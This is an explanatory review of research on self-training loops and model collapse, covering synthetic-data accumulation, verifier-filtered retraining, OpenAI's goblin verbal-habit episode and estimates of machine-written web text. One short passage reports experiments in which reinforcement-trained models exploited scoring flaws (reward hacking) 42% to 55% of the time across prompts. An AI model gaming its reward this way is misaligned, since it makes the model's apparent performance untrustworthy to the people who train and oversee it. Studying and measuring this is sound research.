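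The results for other kinds of data were less uniform. Over eight rounds with a model that generates 3D shapes of drug molecules, replacement raised the loss sharply in the first synthetic round and very little afterwards, while accumulation kept it roughly constant. Under replacement, an image generator trained on photographs of celebrities eventually produced essentially the same face every time. Accumulation preserved the main differences between faces, but the error continued to rise slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite another group's experiment, with a different image model and far less data, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation.

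Accumulation clearly helps, but the evidence that it stops the error from growing is stronger for small language models than for images. All of these loops sampled their synthetic data, so they don't show whether accumulation would work as well with beam search, whose bias does not shrink as the dataset grows.

Accumulation also takes more compute with each round, because the tenth round trains on ten times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues tested a version that takes less compute, in which the pool keeps growing but each round trains on a fixed-size sample of it. Error rose gradually, without the explosive growth they saw under replacement.

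A simple calculation shows why a fixed budget can cost accuracy without causing runaway error. Suppose each model estimates an average from n noisy numbers, then adds n new numbers to the pool, scattered around its estimate with the same amount of noise. The next model trains on n numbers chosen at random from the pool. For large n, the expected squared error of model m, as a multiple of the first model's error, is

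$$1+\sum_{j=2}^{m}\frac{1}{j^2}\left(2-\frac{1}{j-1}\right)+\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right).$$

The sum is the error that new batches add to the pool, and the last term comes from training on only a sample of the pool. The total error is 1.75 for the second model and 2.65 for the tenth, and it levels off at about 2.93. Training on the whole pool would keep it below 1.65, while replacing the old data with each new batch would raise it to 10 by the tenth model. Real networks have other sources of error, so the fixed budget may raise their error by more than this.

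### The dispute over what counts as collapse

The result of the celebrity-face experiment counts as collapse if the term means any increase in error or the loss of rare content. If it means error that grows without limit, the experiment ran for too few rounds to show whether collapse occurs.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that definitions of collapse sometimes change within a single paper. In a 2023 preprint, Shumailov and colleagues defined early collapse as the loss of rare cases and late collapse as the blending of different categories. But the preprint's Gaussian proof is about unlimited growth in the expected error, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to random drift in the mean rather than to the loss of rare cases.

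Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar objection to the preprint's language-model experiment. Perplexity rose at first, then fell back to a plateau between 12.5% and 50% above its starting level. Shumailov and colleagues called this collapse because later models wrote text that the first model would never have produced. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that as one kind of collapse, but say the result meets neither of the preprint's two definitions and doesn't show error growing without limit.

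*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes a definition based on what happens in almost every run, since a company trains a large model once and doesn't average over many attempts. If $\hat\theta_T$ is the model's fitted parameters after T rounds, $\theta^\star$ the true parameters and n the sample size, collapse means that for some distance δ above zero,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\lim_{T\to\infty} P\left(\lVert\hat\theta_T-\theta^\star\rVert\geq\delta\right)=1.$$

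The number of rounds goes to infinity before the sample size does, so a loop can meet this definition even if larger samples greatly delay the damage. The Gaussian loop with replacement is an example. This definition describes a single run better than an average does, but it can't be used to predict how bad the model will be after five rounds.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions come from experiments that delete all earlier data, while AI companies train on ever larger collections. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. These figures support the criticism of experiments with fixed-size datasets, but they don't show how much old or human-written text remained in the collections. Schaeffer and Koyejo, two of the position paper's four authors, also worked on the accumulation experiments,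 so they are partly defending their own earlier conclusion. The paper still describes the loss of rare content as a serious threat.

Their practical suggestion is to report a "profile" of separate measures, which would keep lost variety apart from lost coherence.

### Several models sharing one pool

Most experiments retrain a single model, but the web contains text from many. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models over ten rounds. All the models in a group started as copies of OPT-125m or GPT-2, and each trained on a different part of the same Wikipedia dataset. After every round, Hodel and West shuffled the models' outputs and divided them equally among the models. They generated the text with beam search, kept none of the original continuations and started each round from the previous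 round's weights.

A single model had the lowest perplexity at first because it trained on all the real data. It then deteriorated quickly, while the group of 16 models started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, a group of four did best. With a larger version of OPT, the group of 16 did best. Adding 10% real data or sampling at a temperature of 1 mainly helped the single model, but hardly changed which group size was best.

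Hodel and West attribute the benefit to models learning from one another's different outputs. This is hard to isolate because a model in a group of 16 also trains on only a sixteenth as much synthetic text. If that text is harmful, training on less of it should help even if the models are identical. Hodel and West acknowledge this effect but report that training set size can't account for all the differences. They also measure diversity only by the number of models, so they can't tell whether the models stay different after repeatedly sharing data.

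In Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, the differences between models are the main subject. The paper describes a network in which each model trains on its own real data and on output from itself and others. Let λ be the weight of synthetic data relative to real data, and let $\mu_2$ measure how well connected the network is. If exchanges are symmetrical and every model fits its training mixture well enough, the variance between the models' average outputs satisfies

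$$\text{variance between models}\leq\frac{\text{variance between their real datasets}}{(1+\lambda\mu_2)^2}.$$

When two models give real and synthetic data equal weight and draw their synthetic data equally from both models, λ and $\mu_2$ are both 1, so the variance between the models is at most a quarter of the variance between their real datasets. In experiments with four image generators trained on different kinds of pictures, more synthetic data and denser exchange generally made the models more alike. Sharing outputs may therefore help at first because the models differ, but it may also gradually remove those differences.

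The models could still converge on bad text. Liu and Han had two StableLM models and SmolLM2-1.7B share a pool. When they replayed the seed, the pool's share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.45 in three rounds, and the StableLM models collapsed even though SmolLM2-1.7B's own output stayed at 0.96. With separate seeds, the pool's share stayed above 0.99.

Switching between models doesn't guarantee new text, even without retraining. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked models to rephrase their last sentence. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Sampling usually produced many more distinct sentences over 50 steps, but some sentences still recurred when GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash took turns.

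The source of the shared text matters, as does the number of models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) classifies models by whether they receive information from a stable source, such as a model whose estimates stay fixed. In the settings it analyses, a model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source. A model can avoid collapse even when it trains only on another model's output, as long as that model learns only from stable sources.

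## Experiments in which outputs are checked before reuse

Random sampling does less harm when a verifier checks the outputs. If the verifier rejects most of the bad samples, each one wastes little more than computing time, and a varied set of candidates is more likely to include a right answer.

Suppose a model answers every question correctly 30% of the time. Greedy decoding gives one answer per question, and if that answer is wrong, the check leaves nothing to train on. Eight independent samples include at least one right answer 94% of the time. (If the model instead always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the rest, extra samples don't help.)

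### What an imperfect check lets through

Suppose a check passes 95% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 300 are correct, and the check accepts 285 of them along with 70 of the 700 wrong ones. About 80% of the accepted labels are therefore right. In general, if a share q of the candidates is correct and the check passes correct and wrong ones at rates a and b, the accuracy of the accepted labels is

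$$\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}.$$

Label accuracy depends most on the share of wrong answers the check accepts (b). Halving b to 5% raises the accuracy to 89%, while raising the share of correct answers accepted (a) to 100% only brings it to 81%. Accuracy also depends on the quality of the candidates. If only 10% of them were correct, the same check would produce labels that are 51% accurate.

The accuracy of the second round's labels depends on why the check makes mistakes. If the new model is right 80% of the time and the check errs at random, the next set of labels will be over 97% accurate. But if the check always passes the same kinds of wrong answer, such as programs that fail only on an input the tests don't cover, all the wrong answers in the first training set will be of those kinds. If the new model reproduces them in the same proportions, the check can't reject any, and accuracy stays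 at 80%.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good a check has to be for a simple classifier with two labels. With unlimited data, the classifier learns the right rule if most accepted labels are right, and the opposite rule if most are wrong. The switch happens when the generator's error rate reaches a/(a + b), which is about 90% for the check above.

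### How well a model ranks its own answers

Feng and colleagues also trained a small transformer on 200,000 solved examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, the numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. They generated answers with beams of 1 to 50, then selected the best answer in each beam using either the model's own probabilities or an outside check against the true eigenvalues. The table shows the share of selected answers within 1% of the truth.

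| Beam size | Model picks | Outside check picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 19.7% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 19.5% | 43.1% |
| 25 | 19.3% | 53.2% |
| 50 | 19.2% | 60.4% |

With a beam of 50, the model found an accurate answer three times as often as it ranked one first, and its ranking got slightly worse as the beam widened. The ratio was larger for answers within 0.5% of the truth (2.4% ranked first, 22.9% found anywhere in the beam) and smaller for answers within 2% (65.9% and 90.4%). The model's probabilities therefore seem to be a fair guide to roughly right answers but a poor guide to the last digits. Sharpening would do little here because it relies on the model's most probable answers being good.

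Feng and colleagues retrained on greedy answers, keeping only those within 1% of the truth. Accuracy nearly doubled with this perfect check. When they skipped the check, a new model trained on ten million examples, 50 times the generator's original training set, was still worse than the generator.

They then let some wrong answers through at random. With ten million examples, the new model beat the generator as long as the check passed no more than about half of the wrong answers. At that limit, by my calculation, only about a third of the labels were right. Feng and colleagues regard this turning point as a match for their theory, but for a generator that is wrong 80% of the time, the theory requires a check that passes at most a quarter of the wrong answers. One possible reason for the difference is that wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, while wrong answers to a yes/no question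 are all the same.

A model that writes better summaries isn't always better at selecting training data. When Feng and colleagues used Llama-2 to write news summaries, training on the summaries that were most predictable to Llama-2 produced a model better than the generator. Selecting with Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as choosing at random. The Llama-2 result doesn't contradict the eigenvalue result, because the selection determined which articles to train on, not which of several answers to the same question was best. Feng and colleagues suggest that selecting with Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn from.

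### The price of accepting wrong answers

STaR (2022) and ReST-EM (2024) established the practice of repeatedly training a language model on its own answers, keeping only those that pass a filter. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the filter's quality matters.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to turn a one-paragraph description into a complete video game project. In each round, the current model wrote eight candidates per description. The researchers ran each candidate in a game engine and accepted it only if it launched without errors. They added the accepted projects to 111 reference projects and retrained from the base model's weights. On 25 test descriptions from four kinds of game absent from the training data, the share of projects that launched rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2% over three rounds.

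They also varied the data added in the first round:

| Projects added to the 111 reference projects | Test projects that launched |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| 67 that launched | 13.6% |
| 8 that launched | 11.3% |
| 67 that passed a lenient check | 8.6% |
| 67 copies of reference projects | 5.6% |
| 67 that launched, written by a later model | 22.4% |

The lenient check tested only whether the engine could open the project. It accepted 887 of 888 candidates, of which 73 would launch. Retraining on the projects it accepted eliminated the first round's gain, while retraining on eight projects that launched produced about half of that gain.

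The check tested whether a project launched, but not whether it was the game described. Zhou and colleagues used a separate AI judge, whose verdicts they never used in training, to count the projects that both launched and followed the description. These rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 candidates, but their share of the projects that launched fell from roughly 57% to 34% because the number of launches grew faster.

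With programming exercises, Zhou and colleagues could set the accuracy of the accepted answers exactly. They trained Qwen3-4B for one round on 1,300 solutions, of which a chosen share passed every test:

| Solutions that were correct | Gain on new problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain was almost proportional to the share of correct solutions, so the 80% accurate labels in the opening example should give about 80% of the possible improvement. Randomly discarding three quarters of the correct candidates barely reduced the gain, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. A strict check with eight candidates per problem also worked better than a looser one with 32.

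Wrongly rejected answers do more harm in reinforcement learning, which can train a model to avoid the answers that the check rejects. When Zhou and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning, these wrong rejections pushed the model away from correct solutions.

### Agreement in place of correct answers

Many questions have no test or answer key, so a training loop can instead treat the model's most common answer as correct and reward the model for giving it. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which such rewards showed early promise but led to collapse with longer training. Rewarding agreement also reinforces the model's most common mistakes.

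R-Zero, a self-play system from 2025, also lets a model write the questions. One copy, the Challenger, invents problems, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. If the most common answer makes up a share s of the attempts, the Challenger's reward is

$$\min(s,\,1-s)$$

minus a penalty for repeating questions within the batch. The reward is highest at s = 0.5, where the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless for the Solver. The Solver then trains on the majority answers. This creates a tension, because questions that split the vote are useful practice but also the ones on which the majority is probably least reliable.

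In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds, starting from a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics tests. The score rose to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A larger model's score fell less, from 54.7 after three rounds to 53.1, and stayed above its starting value of 49.2.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to repetition that R-Zero's penalty can't detect. The penalty compares wording within one batch, so the Challenger can reuse problems from earlier batches or reword a problem, for example by replacing chickens and rabbits with cars and wheels. GPT-4o classified 71% of new questions as equivalent to earlier ones at first, and 84% by the end.

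R-Diverse keeps a memory of past questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. To compare the underlying mathematics, it first has another model translate each question into a short program. It also mixes some old questions into the Solver's training. The 4-billion-parameter model improved in every round and reached a final score of 52.6. Removing the memory component lowered that score to 49.6, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it to 50.5.

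R-Diverse still used majority votes as labels, so voting alone doesn't explain R-Zero's decline over these five rounds. The accuracy of the votes wasn't reported, and both versions may have trained on wrong answers.

In other systems, the model checks its own outputs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes CURE, which trains a model to write both programs and their tests without using reference programs. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model samples several solutions, verifies them itself and trains on those it accepts.

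### Label accuracy round by round

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, compared the training labels from each round with the correct answers after training had finished. This comparison measures how many labels were right, which benchmark scores don't show. In their loops, a model solves small problems and a fixed rule combines the answers into a label for a larger one. For example, the model finds a route through each room of a maze, and the rule joins the routes. The problems get larger in every round. Shin and colleagues also ran loops in which the model labelled the larger problems directly.

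| Task and source of labels | Correct in first round | Correct in last round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation, combined | 99.1% | 93.8% | 12 |
| Grid navigation, direct | 0% | 0% | 12 |
| Addition, combined with safeguard | over 96% | over 96% | 8 |
| Addition, combined without safeguard | 38.0% | 3.2% | 8 |
| Linux command sequences, combined | 90.6% | 80.6% | 3 |
| Linux command sequences, direct | 7.9% | 0.5% | 3 |

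These figures cover only the new problem sizes in each round, so a fall in accuracy may not mean that the model got worse. The first grid labels covered two rooms and the last covered thirteen. If the route through each room were right 99.55% of the time, independently of the other rooms, two-room labels would be 99.1% accurate and thirteen-room labels 94.3%. Longer mazes alone can explain almost the whole decline.

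The collapse in addition has a different cause. The rule splits long numbers into blocks, adds each block separately and joins the results, so it can't carry a digit from one block to the next. To add 1160 and 2245, it would join 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 to get 33105 instead of 3405, even though the model added both blocks correctly. The rule fails more often on longer numbers because they have more blocks. In the unfiltered data from the last round, including its shorter sums, 83.5% of labels were wrong, and the rule would have made 83.3% wrong even if the model had added every block correctly.

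The safeguard discards any sum with a carry between blocks, because the rule fails on those sums. This check doesn't require the right answer. With the safeguard, the final model solved 94% of sums with 8 to 23 digits, compared with 34% without it. The model also learned to handle the carries between blocks that the safeguard had excluded, presumably because its training data included carries elsewhere.

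Errors in the components mattered when the starting model was weak. Models that initially solved 99.4% of one-room grids eventually mislabeled 4.7% of thirteen-room grids, while models that initially solved 79.9% mislabeled 77%.

### Models that judge their own code

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared outside checks with the model's own judgement over five rounds of retraining. In each round, the researchers kept 5,000 generated programs and fine-tuned the current model on them. The outside checks tested whether the code compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. The self-checks kept the quarter of the programs that the model found most predictable, or the quarter that it rated most clearly as good.

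The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of Python exercises. For each kind of check, it gives the version with the best final score.

| Model | Start | No check | Best outside check | Best self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

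Every model got much worse, whichever check was used. Three of the four models in this table did best with self-checking. On a second set of exercises, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better with no check than with any of the checks shown here. These scores only weakly support Song and colleagues' conclusion that stable loops need outside verification.

Their argument against self-checking is still reasonable. They prove that if a model gives all of its likely outputs the same chance of acceptance, checking has no effect on the training data. In the experiments, the ratings that models gave their own code rose while its correctness fell. By the fifth round, only 32.0% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder accepted would run, about the same as the 33.4% without a check. With the compile check, 89.8% would run.

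None of the outside checks tested whether a program solved its problem, which was another weakness. Checking only that a game launches without errors is also a limited test, yet it worked in the game experiment. However, Zhou and colleagues kept reference projects in the training data and restarted from the base model each round, while Song and colleagues kept training the same model. These differences may matter as much as the choice of check.

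### What selection leaves out

Even a perfect check biases the training set towards problems that the model can already solve. When Zhou and colleagues drew eight solutions to each of 1,500 programming problems, only 527 problems had a solution that passed every test, so the other 973 added nothing to the training set. A problem that the model gets right 90% of the time also yields nine times as many accepted solutions as one that it gets right 10% of the time, unless the loop limits the number per problem.

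A check can also exclude a whole type of answer. In another of Shin and colleagues' tasks, the model had to find the longest run of repeated symbols in a string. The rule joined two strings and took the longer of their two longest runs as the label, so it missed any longer run that crossed the join. A filter removed most of these wrong labels, and overall accuracy reached 98%. But no correct label contained a run longer than those in the original data. When a run across the join was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part, accuracy was close to zero.

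Selecting outputs for their resemblance to a few real examples can be more damaging. Qiao and colleagues consider institutions such as hospitals, which may have only a small, unrepresentative set of records for comparison. They proved that in accumulating loops the loss of variety follows a power of the number of rounds, so it is fast at first and then slow.

For a rough idea of how fast variance shrinks, suppose each round samples from a bell curve and keeps the half of the samples nearest its centre. The selected half has only 14% of the curve's variance. If the samples are large and all earlier data is retained, the variance of the whole collection falls to 57% of its original value after one round, 14% after ten and about 2% after a hundred. If each round replaces the old data, the variance falls to 2% after two rounds. As a remedy, Qiao and colleagues propose that institutions build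 a shared reference without exchanging their raw data.

### Sampling different approaches

Sampling can also narrow the set of solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem with one method in 27% of samples and with another in 3%. A perfect check preserves this 9-to-1 ratio, but four samples have only an 11% chance of including a correct solution by the rarer method.

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, asked a model directly for different approaches. In one version, the model lists several approaches with an estimated probability for each. In the other, called GROOT, it builds a tree of decisions and picks different paths through it. They then use a separate prompt to get a full solution with each approach. They leave the instruction to use a given approach out of the training examples, so the new model learns to choose one by itself.

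Qwen3-4B was trained for one round on programming problems it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. For equally hard problems from two other collections, the table shows the share solved on a single attempt and the share solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training solutions | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 independent samples per problem, correct ones kept | 0.2% | 5.2% |
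| 64 independent samples at temperature 1.5, correct ones kept | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| 4 from a decision tree, correct ones kept | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| 4 from a decision tree, incorrect ones kept | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| 4 from a list of approaches, correct ones kept | 1.8% | 17.5% |
| 4 from a list of approaches, incorrect ones kept | 1.1% | 14.8% |

Asking for different approaches worked much better than raising the temperature, even with a sixteenth as many samples. The sample budgets exclude the extra request for a list or a tree. Wrong solutions that used varied methods were also better training data than correct solutions from independent sampling.

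This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the gain shrank in proportion to the share of wrong solutions. But their wrong solutions came from ordinary sampling, and they measured success on a single attempt across a wider range of problems. On very hard problems, a failed attempt with an unusual method may still teach the model to try that method. Correctness also helped in Gurung and colleagues' experiment once the approaches were varied.

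The advantage partly persisted after reinforcement learning, when the decision-tree model solved 18.0% of the held-out problems within 64 attempts, compared with 10.9% for the model trained on four independent samples. The list-based model fell from 17.5% to 16.0%. Single-attempt scores remained very low. The experiment covered only one round, so it is unclear whether the variety would last in a longer loop.

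### Improvement without a check

Zhang and colleagues found that one round of retraining can help even with no check on correctness. They took about 10,000 programming problems, sampled one solution to each, removed only empty answers and single-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the share of problems Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The share it solved within five attempts rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%, so the model still gave varied answers to the same problem. All six models they tested improved, though one gained only 2.1 points.

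Their explanation starts with two kinds of position in code, which they call locks and forks. At a lock, only one token is right, though many wrong ones have a little probability. At a fork, several choices could lead to a working program. Lowering the temperature makes errors at locks less likely but also suppresses alternatives at forks, and raising it does the reverse.

Truncation treats locks and forks differently. Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 90%, and the two good options at a fork have 60% and 30%. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only the right token at the lock but both options at the fork. Training on the truncated samples teaches the model to give wrong tokens less probability. A higher temperature can then add variety at the forks with less risk of choosing a wrong token at the locks. Changing the temperature of the original model didn't have the same effect,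 as its best score was 43.5%.

In the most extreme test, Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2.0 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into a mixture of languages. Training on them still raised the score to 48.1%, provided that truncation removed improbable tokens when the new model was tested, so the improvement can't have come mainly from correct solutions.

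The result shows that self-training can work without a verifier, but these experiments trained for only one round, so they don't show that an unchecked loop is safe. Without truncation, performance depended mostly on the product of the training and test temperatures, and was best when that product was about 1.2. In theory, three rounds at temperature 2.0 would flatten the original probabilities as much as one round at temperature 8, so a setting that helps in one round could do harm when repeated.

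## Evidence from deployed models and the public web

Companies rarely explain how their models acquire odd habits, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's GPT-5 models came to fill their metaphors with goblins. OpenAI had reused some of its models' outputs as training data, which created a loop of the kind studied in the laboratory.

### How the goblins spread

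After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, though both words were still too rare to look alarming.

The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI could identify the source: ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

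The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more probable, to teach its models the personality. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for being nerdy was higher for outputs with those words.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions also rose without them, by nearly the same relative amount. (The absolute amounts could still be very different, since a tripling can take a habit from 10% to 30% of answers or from 0.1% to 0.3%.)

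OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more frequent in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became supervised fine-tuning examples, and training on them made the model even more likely to use the words. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habits, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

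OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used creature words less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered training data that contained those words. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it launched without the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins and similar creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who want the goblin references back.

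### Reward or reuse?

There is fairly good evidence that the reward started the habit, since the mentions were concentrated in the personality OpenAI rewarded and received high reward scores. The reward probably also explains much of the spread to other prompts. OpenAI saw mentions rise with and without the Nerdy instructions during the same training, so the spread doesn't seem to have required later fine-tuning on the outputs.

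Reuse is a plausible reason why GPT-5.5 had the habit, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish it. The habit could also have come from the Nerdy reward, if GPT-5.5's own training included it, or from starting weights that already favoured goblins. OpenAI doesn't say whether either was the case. It also removed the reward and filtered the data together, so the fix doesn't show whether reuse was the cause.

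Separating the effect of the reward from that of the reused outputs would take four training runs: one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. OpenAI reports no such experiment. It also doesn't report what share of the fine-tuning examples contained creature words or what decoding settings produced those examples, so we can't tell whether a different temperature would have slowed the spread.

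Smaller experiments suggest that either route can work alone. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, without any reward, on model-written answers that always included the word "Goblin". They trained each model under one of 15 system prompts, then tested it under others. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. After training with some of the other prompts, it stayed mostly under the training prompt. Averaged over three training prompts, the word was 63.5 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under other prompts.

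Across four behaviours, including goblin mentions, a habit tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default. The correlation averaged 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for the Llama model.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning and found that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) spread beyond the training prompt. The models hacked the reward 42% to 55% of the time under the prompts tested. A penalty for departing from the model's original default behaviour cut this to at most 0.2% and kept the gains in accuracy. So a company may be able to keep a rewarded habit from spreading without first identifying it.

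I suspect that the reward made the goblins more common and that reuse helped carry them into the next model. This would fit Roe and colleagues' finding that preference training amplified traits much more reliably than imitation did.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on eight developers' models up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest releases. Users reported both persistent verbal habits and clearer prose. Companies also change models without renaming them. In September 2026, for example, Xiaomi replaced a model that kept repeating the same tool calls and gave the new version the same name. Anyone comparing outputs from before and after the replacement could mistake the repair for a natural decline in the repetition.

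### What laboratories report about their own synthetic data

Meta reported the clearest negative result from a large laboratory in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Training its largest model, Llama 3 405B, on code data it had generated didn't help and could even make it worse. The smaller models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, improved when trained on code data from a larger and more capable model.

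Meta then added execution feedback. The model wrote a solution and tests for it, ran them, and revised the solution when something failed. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision. Meta repeated the process over several rounds, using each improved model to write better data for the next round. This agrees with the controlled experiments on checking outputs by running them, although Meta didn't publish a round-by-round comparison with a loop that lacked these checks.

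*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar filter. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning problem from a model trained by reinforcement learning and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 non-reasoning examples and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set, so the changes that reinforcement learning had made to the weights didn't carry over directly.

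Alibaba used its own models' text much earlier in training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), models from the previous Qwen2.5 family generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code for Qwen3's pretraining, which used 36 trillion tokens in total. This is self-training under the definition used here. Qwen3 is evidently still a strong model, but we can't tell from its scores whether human text would have worked better.

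These laboratories selected or revised the data, or mixed it with other text. OpenAI's 2026 account shows that such selection can miss unwanted mentions of goblins, since an answer that contains one may be correct and well written and so pass a check for correctness.

### How much web text is machine-written?

Models can also train on machine-written text that developers collect from the web by accident. Estimates of how much there is vary with the pages counted and the detector used.

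Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots made by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores how machine-written a text appears. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing.

Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, so the share is higher among newer pages. In the same snapshot, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed such signs. Pew Research Center, which ran the study, cautions that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these aren't a random sample.

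Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages from the Internet Archive by the month they first appeared. By mid-2025, about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The match with Pew's figure is partly a coincidence, because Pew measured a year later and included everything dated since late 2022.

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in many languages and corrected for the mistakes AI detectors make.

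| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 32.8% |

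Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share's growth also sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 27.5% on the least central websites (those with the fewest important links to them), 11.6% on the most central ones, and about 6% on .edu and .gov pages.

### How reliable are the detectors?

Every detector is more accurate on some kinds of pages than on others. Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram flagged as AI-generated about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which were presumably written by humans. It agreed with a commercial detector from the same company on 96% of pages. Because most pages are human-written, the two detectors could agree that often overall while disagreeing about many of the other pages.

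Dolezal and colleagues used the commercial detector Pangram v3, which made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words in their tests. It also flagged almost no text from before ChatGPT as AI-written, which suggests false alarms were rare on real pages too.

Visokay and colleagues got worse results from Open Pangram. They set it to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections, but on web pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The company's newer commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, so Open Pangram's flags were almost certainly false alarms. Open Pangram also caught only about 72% of fully machine-written English text and 36% of machine-written text in other languages.

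If a detector flags a share F of all pages, catches a share s of machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, the true share is

$$p = \frac{F-f}{s-f}.$$

With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 72%, Pew's 10% corresponds to a true share of machine-written pages of about 13%, still far below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages. For the true share in Pew's sample to be 32.8%, Open Pangram would have to have caught only about 28% of the machine-written pages.

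That is possible, since the two studies used different cut-offs. They also prepared the text differently. Pew used all of a page's body text, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages where it was shorter than 500 characters. I don't know which difference matters most. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, the uncertainty about English web text is much wider than either study's margin of error.

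### Why the figures don't show that models are degrading

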